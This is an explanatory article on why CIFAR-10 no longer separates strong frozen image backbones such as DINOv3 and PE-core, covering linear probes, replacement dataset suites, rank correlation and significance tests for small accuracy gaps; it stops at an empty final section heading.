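# Benchmark saturation in image classification: why CIFAR-10 no longer separates strong pretrained models, and what replacement suites achieve

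## CIFAR-10, frozen pretrained models and what a benchmark is for

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Researchers have long used it as a benchmark for image classification, meaning a fixed set of images and a fixed scoring rule that let anyone compare their model's results with other people's. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) reported accuracies from 83% to 98% for a decade's worth of classifiers. Results were much closer together by August 2025, when *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) reported scores for nine large pretrained networks on the same test images, and eight of them scored between 99.3% and 99.6%.

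The older classifiers learned from CIFAR-10's own training images. The newer models are frozen backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers and whose weights are not updated on CIFAR-10. A small classifier then uses those numbers to label the image. Most of these networks now score within 30 images of one another on the benchmark's 10,000 test images.

Researchers have responded by repairing the CIFAR-10 test set and assembling suites of more varied datasets to replace it. Some suites rank specific models that anyone can download. Others rank methods of training or adapting models, and a suite that suits one of these purposes may not suit the other.

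### The dataset and its record scores

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Groups at MIT and New York University had gathered the pictures by typing about 75,000 nouns into internet search engines, and the search terms were poor labels. According to Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, the CIFAR-10 researchers chose suitable search terms for each class, paid students to pick out the images that fitted, checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images each. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the standard split as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images chosen at random from each class.

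CIFAR-10's classes are narrower than their names suggest. Recht and colleagues found that 25 search terms per class account for more than 95% of the images, and that the most common term for the "airplane" class is "stealth bomber".

Classification was not even the original purpose. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, was training a generative model, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository dates the dataset's career as a classification benchmark to afterwards. (Tiny Images itself is gone. Its makers retracted it over sensitive content, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository notes.)

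Scores rose quickly at first. In August 2010 a convolutional deep belief network classified 78.9% of the test images correctly. Maxout networks reached 90.6% in February 2013, wide residual networks 96.0% in May 2016 and Shake-Shake networks 97.1% a year later. In May 2018 AutoAugment, which searches for useful ways of distorting the training images, reached 98.5%. The teams did not all prepare their images the same way, so a difference of a tenth of a point between two of these records means little.

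Until then, most record networks had started from random weights and learned from CIFAR-10 alone. Pretraining then became the main approach. The Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, reached 99.5% in 2021. It was first trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of 300 million labelled images, and its weights were then adjusted to CIFAR-10.

### Scoring a frozen backbone

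Adjusting all the weights of a pretrained network to a new dataset is called fine-tuning. Frozen evaluation skips it, and works as follows.

The tester first enlarges the picture, because current backbones are built for images much larger than 32 pixels a side. Siméoni and colleagues resize images to 448 pixels for networks with 14-pixel patches and to 512 for networks with 16-pixel patches, then crop to the central square, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is the whole image. Either way the network receives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, so each patch covers the area of one original pixel. The enlargement puts the picture into a format the network can use but adds no detail.

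The network then processes the enlarged picture once and outputs a feature vector *z*, which has 1,536 numbers for the largest DINOv2 network and 4,096 for the largest DINOv3. Because the weights never change, the tester can store all 60,000 vectors and doesn't need to run the network on those images again.

On the stored vectors the tester fits a linear probe, usually logistic regression. It has one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each class, and gives class $k$ the probability

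$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \exp(w_j^\top z + b_j)}$$

Fitting means finding the weights and offsets that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{50{,}000} \log p(y_i \mid z_i) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{10} \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$. The left-hand term is large when the probe gives the right class a low probability; the right-hand term discourages large weights. With 4,096 features the probe has 40,970 adjustable numbers, against about seven billion frozen ones in the backbone. To choose λ, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, searched between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶ for the value that did best on images held back from training, then put those images back and fitted the probe again.

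The probe predicts the class with the highest probability for each of the 10,000 test images, and accuracy is the share it gets right. Each image counts for 0.01 of a percentage point, so a score of 99.5% means fifty mistakes.

The linear probe is deliberately weak. Radford and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can make up for bad features and so hide the failures of pretraining that a developer wants to see. Fine-tuning also has many more settings to tune, which matters when evaluating 66 models on 27 datasets, or 1,782 combinations. But a probe score understates what a backbone can do. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned their largest network on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and accuracy rose from 86.5% with a probe to 88.5%. A linear probe therefore ranks models by their features before fine-tuning, and someone who plans to fine-tune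 may need a different ranking.

### Pretraining with text and without

Most of the strong frozen backbones of recent years come from one of two kinds of pretraining.

Some pretrained models learn from images paired with text. The best-known is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which outputs a vector. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and adjusts the weights so that the vectors of the *N* true pairs point in similar directions and those of the *N*² − *N* false combinations point apart. With *N* at 32,768, each step involves more than a billion combinations. SigLIP uses the same method with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each combination separately as true or false. PE-core, from the Perception Encoder family, also learns from images and text, and Siméoni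 and colleagues report that its largest version processed 86 billion samples in training.

Meta trained its DINO models with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without human labels or captions. Oquab and colleagues describe two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", which receive different crops of the same picture. Training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student is also trained to match the teacher's output for patches that are blanked out in the student's copy of the picture. For DINOv2, the team selected 142 million images from a web crawl of 1.2 billion and removed near-copies of test images from every benchmark they planned to use. DINOv3 scales the approach up to a model with seven billion weights.

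CLIP can also classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The text network turns the class names into vectors, and CLIP assigns each image to the class with the nearest vector. ViT-L/14, one of the large CLIP networks, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 zero-shot and 98.0% with a linear probe. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the 98.0% figure in a discussion of zero-shot results, though it is the linear-probe score.

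The label budget is the number of labelled training images that the rules allow, and it can range from none to the full training set. CIFAR-10's is 50,000, or 5,000 per class, which is large compared with most practical problems. Radford and colleagues also fitted probes on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, which for ten classes would mean 10 to 160 labels.

Benchmarks with few labels and benchmarks with many can rank models differently without either being wrong. With 16 labels per class, the best features outside CLIP came from BiT-M, a residual network pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K collection. With full training sets, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 beat BiT-M by almost five points on average over 27 datasets.

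### What people use a benchmark for

The most obvious use of a benchmark is choosing a model. Suppose someone building a photo sorter is choosing between DINOv3 and PE-core. On CIFAR-10, DINOv3 scores 99.6% and PE-core scores 99.5%, a difference of about ten test images. That is too small to guide the decision, so they could just as well choose by price.

Comparing training methods is harder, because the score of a checkpoint (one released set of trained weights) also depends on the data, the size of the network and the computing budget. A gap between two checkpoints therefore doesn't show which factor caused it, so researchers change one factor at a time. Oquab and colleagues developed the DINOv2 recipe from an older one, iBOT, through ten successive changes, and ImageNet accuracy under a nearest-neighbour classifier rose from 74.5% to 82.0%. No single change added more than 2.3 points,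 and several added less than half a point. A benchmark where scores can rise by only another half a point can't show gains like these.

Benchmarks are also used to track progress over time, but CIFAR-10 alone would show very little progress between DINOv2 and DINOv3. The CIFAR-10 score rose from 99.5% to 99.6%, while the score on a set of German traffic signs rose from 78.2% to 87.5% in tests by Siméoni and colleagues.

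All of these uses depend on discriminative power, a benchmark's ability to show differences between models that exceed its measurement error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models statistically and are also close to the ceiling. The paper studied language-model benchmarks, but the definition also applies to image classification. If the top models are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again.

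A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can reach given that some test labels are wrong or ambiguous. It is usually below 100%, and few benchmarks have a good estimate of it. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. This is practical, but it makes saturation hard to tell from stagnation, because the top models are then near the "ceiling" by definition.

Scores can also bunch at the bottom. A floor effect is the loss of discriminative power when all models score close to chance or zero. Rendered SST2 comes near to one for networks pretrained without captions. Models have to classify pictures of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing gets about half of them right. In the linear-probe results of Radford and colleagues, these networks mostly scored between 52% and 59%, too close to chance to show much about which was better. CLIP ViT-L/14,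 whose training included a good deal of text, reached 80.8%, well above chance.

Saturation may also mean that the task can count as solved, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, provided the benchmark was a valid test. That seems true of sorting thumbnails into CIFAR-10's ten classes, where a frozen network with a probe on top now makes about one mistake in 200. People whose problem closely resembles this one can stop comparing models, but the ranking can mislead them if they apply it to a different problem.

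### Comparing two rankings

Whether a ranking carries over is a question about rank correlation, the agreement between two orderings of the same models. There are two common measures. Spearman's rho takes the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ models without ties. Kendall's tau looks at pairs. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs. Both measures are 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

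If one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, then B and C have each moved one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The benchmarks order five of the six pairs the same way and one pair oppositely, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If instead A had dropped from first to last and the others had each moved up one, rho would be −0.2 and tau 0. Rho gives long moves more weight because it squares them.

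The rank correlation between two tests depends heavily on which models are included. Recht and colleagues collected about 2,000 new images in the style of CIFAR-10 and ranked thirty classifiers on both the old test set and the new one. The rank changes they list give a rho of about 0.98, but the classifiers' accuracy on the original test set ranged from 82.0% to 97.1%, and hardly any second test would put the weakest above the strongest. The top five were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and among them rho is 0.1 and tau is exactly 0. Some of that reshuffling is chance, since the confidence intervals on the new images all overlap, but the old ranking also gave little basis for choosing between the five.

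## Nine frozen models on CIFAR-10 and eleven other small datasets

The near-tie on CIFAR-10 comes from a larger comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, who fitted linear probes to nine frozen models on twelve small datasets. The other eleven are CIFAR-100 (similar thumbnails in 100 classes), Food-101, SUN397 (scenes), Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, Pascal VOC 2007 (everyday objects), DTD (textures), Oxford Pets, Caltech101 (objects), Oxford Flowers and CUB (bird species). An older study of ImageNet networks made this set standard. Oquab and colleagues used it for DINOv2, with CUB in place of Birdsnap, another bird dataset, which was no longer fully available.

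PE-core, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP learned from images paired with text. DINOv2, DINOv3, Web-DINO and Franca learned from images alone. AM-RADIOv2.5 learned by imitating several other networks, including a CLIP model and DINOv2. The nine models range from about one billion weights to 18 billion for EVA-CLIP, and their training data differ, so differences in their results can't be attributed to training method alone.

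### Where the differences come from

The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the datasets, with the models in order of their average over all twelve.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Flowers | CIFAR-100 | SUN397 | Aircraft | CUB | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core | 99.5 | 99.5 | 95.3 | 85.2 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 82.8 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
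| SigLIP 2 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| DINOv3 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| AIMv2 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 93.3 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| EVA-CLIP | 99.5 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| DINOv2 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 78.9 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| Web-DINO | 99.5 | 99.6 | 93.4 | 77.5 | 88.8 | 78.9 | 90.2 |
| Franca | 98.6 | 97.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 |

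CIFAR-10 separates Franca, which makes about 140 mistakes, from the other eight models, which make 40 to 70. Among those eight, the CIFAR-10 score does not predict the average score. Eight pairs of models are in the same order on both scores, eight are in opposite orders, and the remaining twelve tie on at least one score, so Kendall's tau is 0. DINOv3, for example, ranks first on CIFAR-10 but fourth on average.

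Scores on Flowers are even closer. The same eight models are within 0.2 points of each other, or about 12 of the 6,149 test images, and PE-core, the best model on average, comes last among them. Dropping CIFAR-10 and Flowers from the average, which leaves ten datasets, does not change the order of the nine models.

PE-core leads DINOv3 by an average of 1.5 points, or about 18 points summed over the twelve datasets. SUN397 accounts for 4.1 of those points and Aircraft for 3.8. DINOv3 is ahead only on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers. Web-DINO trails PE-core by about 52 points in total, including 14.4 on CUB, 8.3 on textures and 7.7 on scenes.

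(The Caltech101 scores need some care. For the four models trained with text, the published table has the same number under Caltech101 as under CUB, and these rows don't add up to the printed averages. The averages imply Caltech101 scores between about 95% and 97.5%, so this looks like a copying error. The totals above use the printed averages.)

A dataset can spread models' scores widely and still rank the models differently from other datasets. The eight leading models span 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, but its tau with the twelve-dataset average is only 0.18, compared with 0.61 for SUN397. SigLIP 2 is third on average but last of the eight on CIFAR-100. These tau values are rough because they are based on only eight models, and each dataset is part of the average, which if anything raises its tau.

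The average also depends on which datasets are in it. On SUN397, Cars and VOC, every model trained with text beats every model trained on images alone. Oquab and colleagues had already remarked that this group of benchmarks favours text-guided pretraining. A suite with fewer scenes and cars might be just as good, but it would narrow PE-core's lead over DINOv3.

Two models with nearly equal averages can still differ by several points on individual datasets. EVA-CLIP and DINOv3 are 0.1 point apart on average, but EVA-CLIP is 3.9 points better on scenes and 6.6 points worse on aircraft. For classifying photographs of aircraft, the Aircraft column is a better guide than the average.

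CIFAR-10 was more informative only a few years ago, when people were comparing different frozen models. In the 2023 DINOv2 paper, the original DINO scored 97.2%, OpenCLIP's largest network (an open reproduction of CLIP) scored 98.7%, and DINOv2's largest network scored 99.5%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores was about 230 test images.

### Why a linear classifier is enough

A plausible explanation is that CIFAR-10's ten classes are broad categories of common animals and vehicles, and the pretraining data contained so many images of them that a linear classifier can separate the classes using the backbones' features. There is good evidence that the classes are well separated in those features, but the reasons for this are less certain.

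A probe that classifies 99.5% of unseen images correctly shows that ten linear functions separate the classes almost completely, but those functions were fitted using 50,000 labels. Finding the classes without any labels is a harder test. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) ran this test with a method called TURTLE.

TURTLE looks for a way of labelling the images that leaves wide gaps between the classes. Take just two classes, and let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$ and $\tau(x)$ its proposed label, +1 or −1. The best flat boundary for that labelling is the shortest vector $w$ with

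$$\tau(x)\, w^\top \phi(x) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every image } x,$$

and the distance from the boundary to the nearest image, called the margin, is $1/\lVert w \rVert$. An arbitrary labelling will usually have a tiny margin or no separating boundary at all. A labelling that follows real groups in the features will have a large one.

Trying every possible labelling is out of the question, so TURTLE improves one step by step. A linear function with weights $\theta$ proposes soft labels $\tau_\theta$. A linear classifier then trains for ten steps to reproduce them, and TURTLE adjusts $\theta$ so that the classifier's job gets easier. It repeats this 6,000 times. With features from $K$ backbones, the quantity it minimises is

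$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(w_k \phi_k(x),\, \tau_\theta(x)\big) \; - \; \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\bar{\tau}_k)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly classifier $w_k$ reproduces the labels and $H(\bar{\tau}_k)$, the entropy of the class proportions, is largest when all classes are equally common. Without the entropy term, the easiest solution would be to put every image in one class. The method knows only how many classes there are. At the end, the researchers match its groups to the true classes in the most favourable way and count how many images agree.

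With features from DINOv2 and one of several CLIP networks, TURTLE recovered CIFAR-10's classes without labels at 98.5% to 99.0% accuracy. A linear probe on DINOv2 trained with all 50,000 labels scores 99.5%, so the labels add at most one percentage point. K-means, an older method that groups vectors around central points, reached only 64% to 86% on such combinations. The classes are well separated but don't form the round clusters that k-means works best on.

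On Flowers, TURTLE scored 99.7% without labels, the same as the DINOv2 probe scored with them. But on the German traffic signs it scored only 36% to 43%, compared with 80.1% for the probe. The entropy term may explain part of that failure, because it favours classes of equal size and the traffic sign classes vary in size, unlike CIFAR-10's.

TURTLE's accuracy also depends on the backbone. With features from only one of CLIP's residual networks, it scored between 57% and 77% on CIFAR-10, although labelled probes on most of those networks exceed 90%. A labelled probe can succeed even when the classes are much less obvious in the features than they are in DINOv2's.

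CIFAR-10 may be easy partly because its ten classes are coarse. The eight leading models score lower on CIFAR-100, between 92.7% and 96.0%, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as well as finer classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarseness. Gadetsky and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running TURTLE on four subsets of ImageNet that have both coarse and fine labels for the same images. On a subset of living things, the coarse classes were easier, as one would expect, and TURTLE scored 96.0% with 17 coarse classes and 87.0% with 68 fine ones. On the other three subsets, the coarse classes were harder. In one of them, accuracy was 73.1% with 13 classes and 85.5% with 260.

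The researchers suspect that the coarse classes in those subsets are too varied. If so, having few classes makes a dataset easier only when each class is a natural group, such as frogs. Flowers is consistent with this, since it has 102 classes, each a single species, and is as easy as CIFAR-10. These experiments used no labels, however, and a linear probe, which is trained on labels, might separate the coarse classes better than TURTLE did.

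The role of pretraining data is harder to determine. Oquab and colleagues pretrained one network on ImageNet-22k (14 million images) and another on the same collection without the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet benchmark. The second network's linear-probe accuracy on that benchmark was 85.3%, compared with 85.9% for the first. So a backbone hardly needs pretraining on the exact classes it will later classify. But the data still included close relatives of the missing categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a network would perform if it were pretrained without any images of animals.

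Another of their experiments fits the idea that common objects are easy to classify because they appear often in training images. They trained the same architecture for the same number of steps on either 142 million random web images or 142 million selected ones. The model trained on random images scored 2.5 points lower on ImageNet and 14.3 points lower on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species. Any large crawl includes ordinary objects but may miss rare species. Web-DINO, whose developers scaled up without selecting their data, shows the same pattern, scoring 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78.9% on CUB.

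None of these pretraining experiments measured CIFAR-10 itself. A direct test would remove all pictures of cats, trucks and the other eight classes from the pretraining data and then fit the probe again. Until someone does that, the claim that exposure to such objects explains the CIFAR-10 scores remains a conjecture, if a reasonable one. (Pretraining data may also contain some of the test images, which would raise scores for a less interesting reason.)

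### Traffic signs, logos and products

Siméoni and colleagues also compared DINOv3 with DINOv2 and PE-core on six datasets where reading characters helps: German traffic signs (GTSRB), two sets of logos (Logo-2K+ and FlickrLogos-32) and three of products (RP2K, Products-10K and SOProducts). The table shows those results beside the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Logo-2K+ | FlickrLogos-32 | RP2K | Products-10K | SOProducts |
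|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 99.5 | 78.2 | 52.9 | 83.6 | 91.4 | 70.8 | 57.6 |
| DINOv3 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 74.5 | 65.2 |
| PE-core | 99.5 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |

DINOv3 and PE-core are nearly tied on CIFAR-10, but DINOv3 is about 7 points behind on traffic signs and on Logo-2K+, and more than 15 behind on SOProducts, a set of online product photographs. On SOProducts, DINOv3 gives roughly 35 wrong answers per hundred and PE-core gives 19, so someone choosing between them for a shopping application could not rely on their CIFAR-10 scores. DINOv3 leads only on RP2K, a set of retail products.

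The DINOv3 paper explains this by arguing that a model trained without captions has a much harder time learning what written characters stand for. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training otherwise identical models with and without text. Its results also suggest that captions aren't the only factor. DINOv3 gained 33 points over DINOv2 on Logo-2K+ without using captions, which closed most of the gap to PE-core. On FlickrLogos-32, however, DINOv2 was 15.4 points behind PE-core, and DINOv3 is still 12.7 behind.

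Gadetsky and colleagues measured a similar gap between older models. CLIP ViT-B/16, a fairly small network, scores 95.9% on CIFAR-10 with a linear probe, compared with 99.5% for DINOv2. On the traffic signs, CLIP leads by 88.3% to 80.1%. CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 also clearly beats DINOv2 at counting objects and at guessing the country where a photograph was taken. Counting doesn't involve reading, so DINOv2's weakness doesn't seem to be limited to recognizing characters.

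The tie on CIFAR-10 also hides differences in DINOv3's favour. On iNaturalist 2021, another species dataset, DINOv3 scores 89.8% and PE-core 87.0%. The gap is much larger on AmsterTime, which tests matching archival pictures of Amsterdam with modern street views of the same place. DINOv3's mean average precision there, a measure of how high the right matches rank, is 56.5, compared with 23.1 for PE-core. PE-core looks like the better choice for logos, and DINOv3 for recognising a particular building. A suite has to include both kinds of task to show these strengths, and no single ranking can express both.

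### What model papers reported in 2026

Several papers from 2026 evaluate frozen models without CIFAR-10. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich et al., 2026) presents a successor to AM-RADIO that imitates SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and a segmentation model. It reports results on ImageNet, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and tasks that involve matching points between images, but not on any of the twelve small classification tests or the six text-heavy ones. The results suggest that a developer might prefer segmentation because it separates models more clearly. The eight networks in the main comparison are within 1.2 points of each other under nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet, but range from 42.7 to 55.9 on ADE20K, a segmentation dataset.

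Other papers use only some of the twelve datasets. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fits simple classifiers to frozen networks, including PE-core and SigLIP 2. Its eleven datasets include eight of the twelve, leaving out CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, VOC and CUB. It trains on only 1 to 16 labeled images per class, which makes even familiar datasets harder. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) keeps CIFAR-100 in its main evaluation and reports object recognition with very few classes in an appendix.

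*Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) keeps Food, Aircraft, Pets and Flowers. It drops CIFAR-10 but retains Flowers, the other dataset with almost no room for improvement. Its three DINO reference models, all of the medium "base" size, score between 99.59% and 99.69% on Flowers, a difference of about six images. On Aircraft, the same models score between 70.8% and 82.0%.

The Aircraft results also show that a ranking of model families holds only for particular checkpoints under a particular protocol. In this paper the base-size DINOv3 beats the base-size DINOv2 by eight points, while in the DINOv3 paper the largest DINOv2 is 0.3 points ahead of the largest DINOv3. SigLIP 2 scores 62.8% at base size in this paper and 88.7% with a much larger network in the DINOv3 paper. Those two SigLIP 2 networks also use different image resolutions, 256 and 512 pixels respectively, so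 size isn't the only difference.

Saturation is hardly a concern when small datasets are used to compare training methods for weak models. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) pretrains small networks on a few million captioned images and probes them on ImageNet and ten other datasets. With the smaller of its two training collections, scores range from about 10% on one dataset to almost 80% on another. *Carve VFM* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks for particular tasks, uses twelve datasets that include medical images and, unlike the DINOv3 comparison, reports a margin of error for each score. For the full-size network, that margin reaches a whole point on one dataset.

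Many developers, however, seem to have settled on ImageNet. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports linear-probe results only on ImageNet, and *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses it for its linear probe. *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with ADE20K, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) pairs it with video datasets.

ImageNet leaves more room for improvement than CIFAR-10, but the leading scores are close there too. *MoE-ViE* reports 88.85% for its own network and 88.80% for PE-core, a lead of 25 images in 50,000. *Xray-Visual Models* claims a new record of 89.3%, against 89.22% for the largest Perception Encoder, but Siméoni and colleagues measured 89.3% for PE-core. The three papers' figures for what appears to be the same network differ by up to half a point, several times the lead reported for either newer model.

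## When score differences are too small to rank models

A model that leads another by ten images on CIFAR-10, or by 25 on ImageNet, may be ahead only because of which photographs ended up in the test set. Standard formulas estimate how large a lead to expect from chance alone.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Miller was writing about language models, but the reasoning also works for photographs. People want to know how often a model would be right across the whole population, and its test score is an estimate of that. If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

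$$SE(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Recht and colleagues give an interval of about ±0.6 points for a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 90% and ±0.3 points for 97%. At 99.5%, the formula gives ±0.14 points.

For two scores from independent tests, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

In the comparison of nine frozen models, DINOv3 scored 99.6% and PE-core scored 99.5%. Their standard errors are 0.063 and 0.071 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.095 points, and the gap of 0.1 points has a z-score of 1.06. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. Researchers usually want that probability, the p-value, to be below 5%, which requires a z-score of at least 1.96. DINOv3 leads by about ten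 images, and by this calculation it would need to lead by about 19 to meet that threshold.

Confidence intervals get narrower as accuracy rises, but the gaps between models shrink faster. Suppose one model makes a fifth fewer mistakes than another. If they score 92% and 90% on CIFAR-10, the gap is 200 images and z is about 4.9. If they score 99.6% and 99.5%, the gap is ten images and z is 1.06, which is too small to rank the models.

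Larger gaps on CIFAR-10 can still separate models. DINOv3 leads SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 by 0.3 points, which gives a z of about 2.9, and it leads Franca by more. CIFAR-10 can't rank the five models at 99.5% against each other or, by this z-test, against DINOv3.

### Two models, the same images

Both models classified the same 10,000 images, but the calculation so far assumes that each had its own random set. Some images are hard for almost any model, and an image that both models get wrong lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. A paired test accounts for these shared errors.

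The usual choice is McNemar's test, which considers only the images where exactly one model is right. Let $b$ be the number that only model A gets right and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these images is like a coin toss, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

DINOv3 makes about 40 mistakes and PE-core about 50, so the difference $b-c$ is 10 regardless of how many mistakes they share. The sum $b+c$ depends on the overlap, and the table shows some possibilities. Its last column gives p-values from an exact coin-toss calculation, which is more reliable than the z-score when the counts are this small.

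| Shared mistakes | Only DINOv3 wrong | Only PE-core wrong | z | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 1.83 | 0.10 |
| 35 | 5 | 15 | 2.24 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.002 |

The same two published scores can be good evidence that DINOv3 is better or hardly any, depending on how many mistakes the models share. With the exact test, the lead is significant only if they share at least 35. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates this with two invented models that score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 images. The p-value is 0.004 if the images that only one model classifies correctly split 11 to 1, and 0.11 if they split 25 to 15.

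The number of mistakes two models share can't be calculated from their accuracies alone, but one study gives some evidence of what to expect. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks drawn at random from an automated architecture search. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and a typical pair was either both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images. On the 10,000-image test set, that means about 320 mistakes per network and 250 disagreements per pair, so a pair shared about 195 mistakes, or 61% of each network's total. If the networks had made their mistakes independently, a pair would have shared about ten.

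If DINOv3 and PE-core also shared 61% of their mistakes, they would have about 27 in common and z would be about 1.7, just short of significance. Their overlap could be lower, since networks from one search probably resemble each other more than these two do. It could also be higher, because strong models tend to be marked wrong on the same mislabeled images, which may account for much of the error remaining at 99.5% accuracy.

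A benchmark can have far fewer images that help distinguish models than its nominal size suggests. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested eleven deliberately different models on ImageNet, including CLIP and a self-supervised network. They classed 46.0% of the images as trivial, because nearly every model got them right, and 11.5% as impossible, because nearly every model got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could account for differences between the models. On these images alone, the models' mistakes overlapped much less, in many cases hardly more than chance would predict.

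The proportion of images that help rank the models must be far smaller on CIFAR-10. The eight leading frozen models make at most about 470 mistakes in total, even allowing for rounding, so at least 95% of the test images are classified correctly by all eight and don't affect the ranking.

Publishing per-image predictions would let anyone run the paired test. Miller recommends that technical reports give paired differences and their standard errors, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, asks leaderboard maintainers to release question-level results. Sharing predictions would be easy for frozen backbones, since a list of 10,000 predicted classes is a small file.

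But comparing predictions might not show which model is better either. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examines statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and uses the common target of 80%. For McNemar's test, power depends on test set size, the true gap and how often the models agree. Suppose DINOv3 really is 0.1 points better. If the models disagree on 20 images in every 10,000, a test set of CIFAR-10's size has about a 61% chance of showing a significant difference. If they disagree on 50, the chance is about 29%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 16,000 images in the first case and 39,000 in the second.

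Extra test images are sometimes available. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, originally had a larger test set, and *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed the 50,000 test images that had been lost. New test images for CIFAR-10 have to come from another source, so they may be harder or easier than the old ones.

Comparing many models makes false alarms more likely. Eight models form 28 pairs, and at the 5% level one or two would appear different by luck even if all eight models were equally good. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to about 0.0018. DINOv3's lead over PE-core would not meet that threshold even if PE-core had misclassified every image that DINOv3 did, plus ten more. The correction also raises the risk of overlooking real differences. Someone who had planned to compare only these two models wouldn't need it.

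*MoE-ViE* reports a lead over PE-core of 25 images in 50,000 on ImageNet, which is even weaker evidence of a real difference. In an unpaired test, z is about 0.25. The lead would be significant in a paired test only if the two networks shared nearly 99% of their mistakes.

### Rounding, probe settings and random seeds

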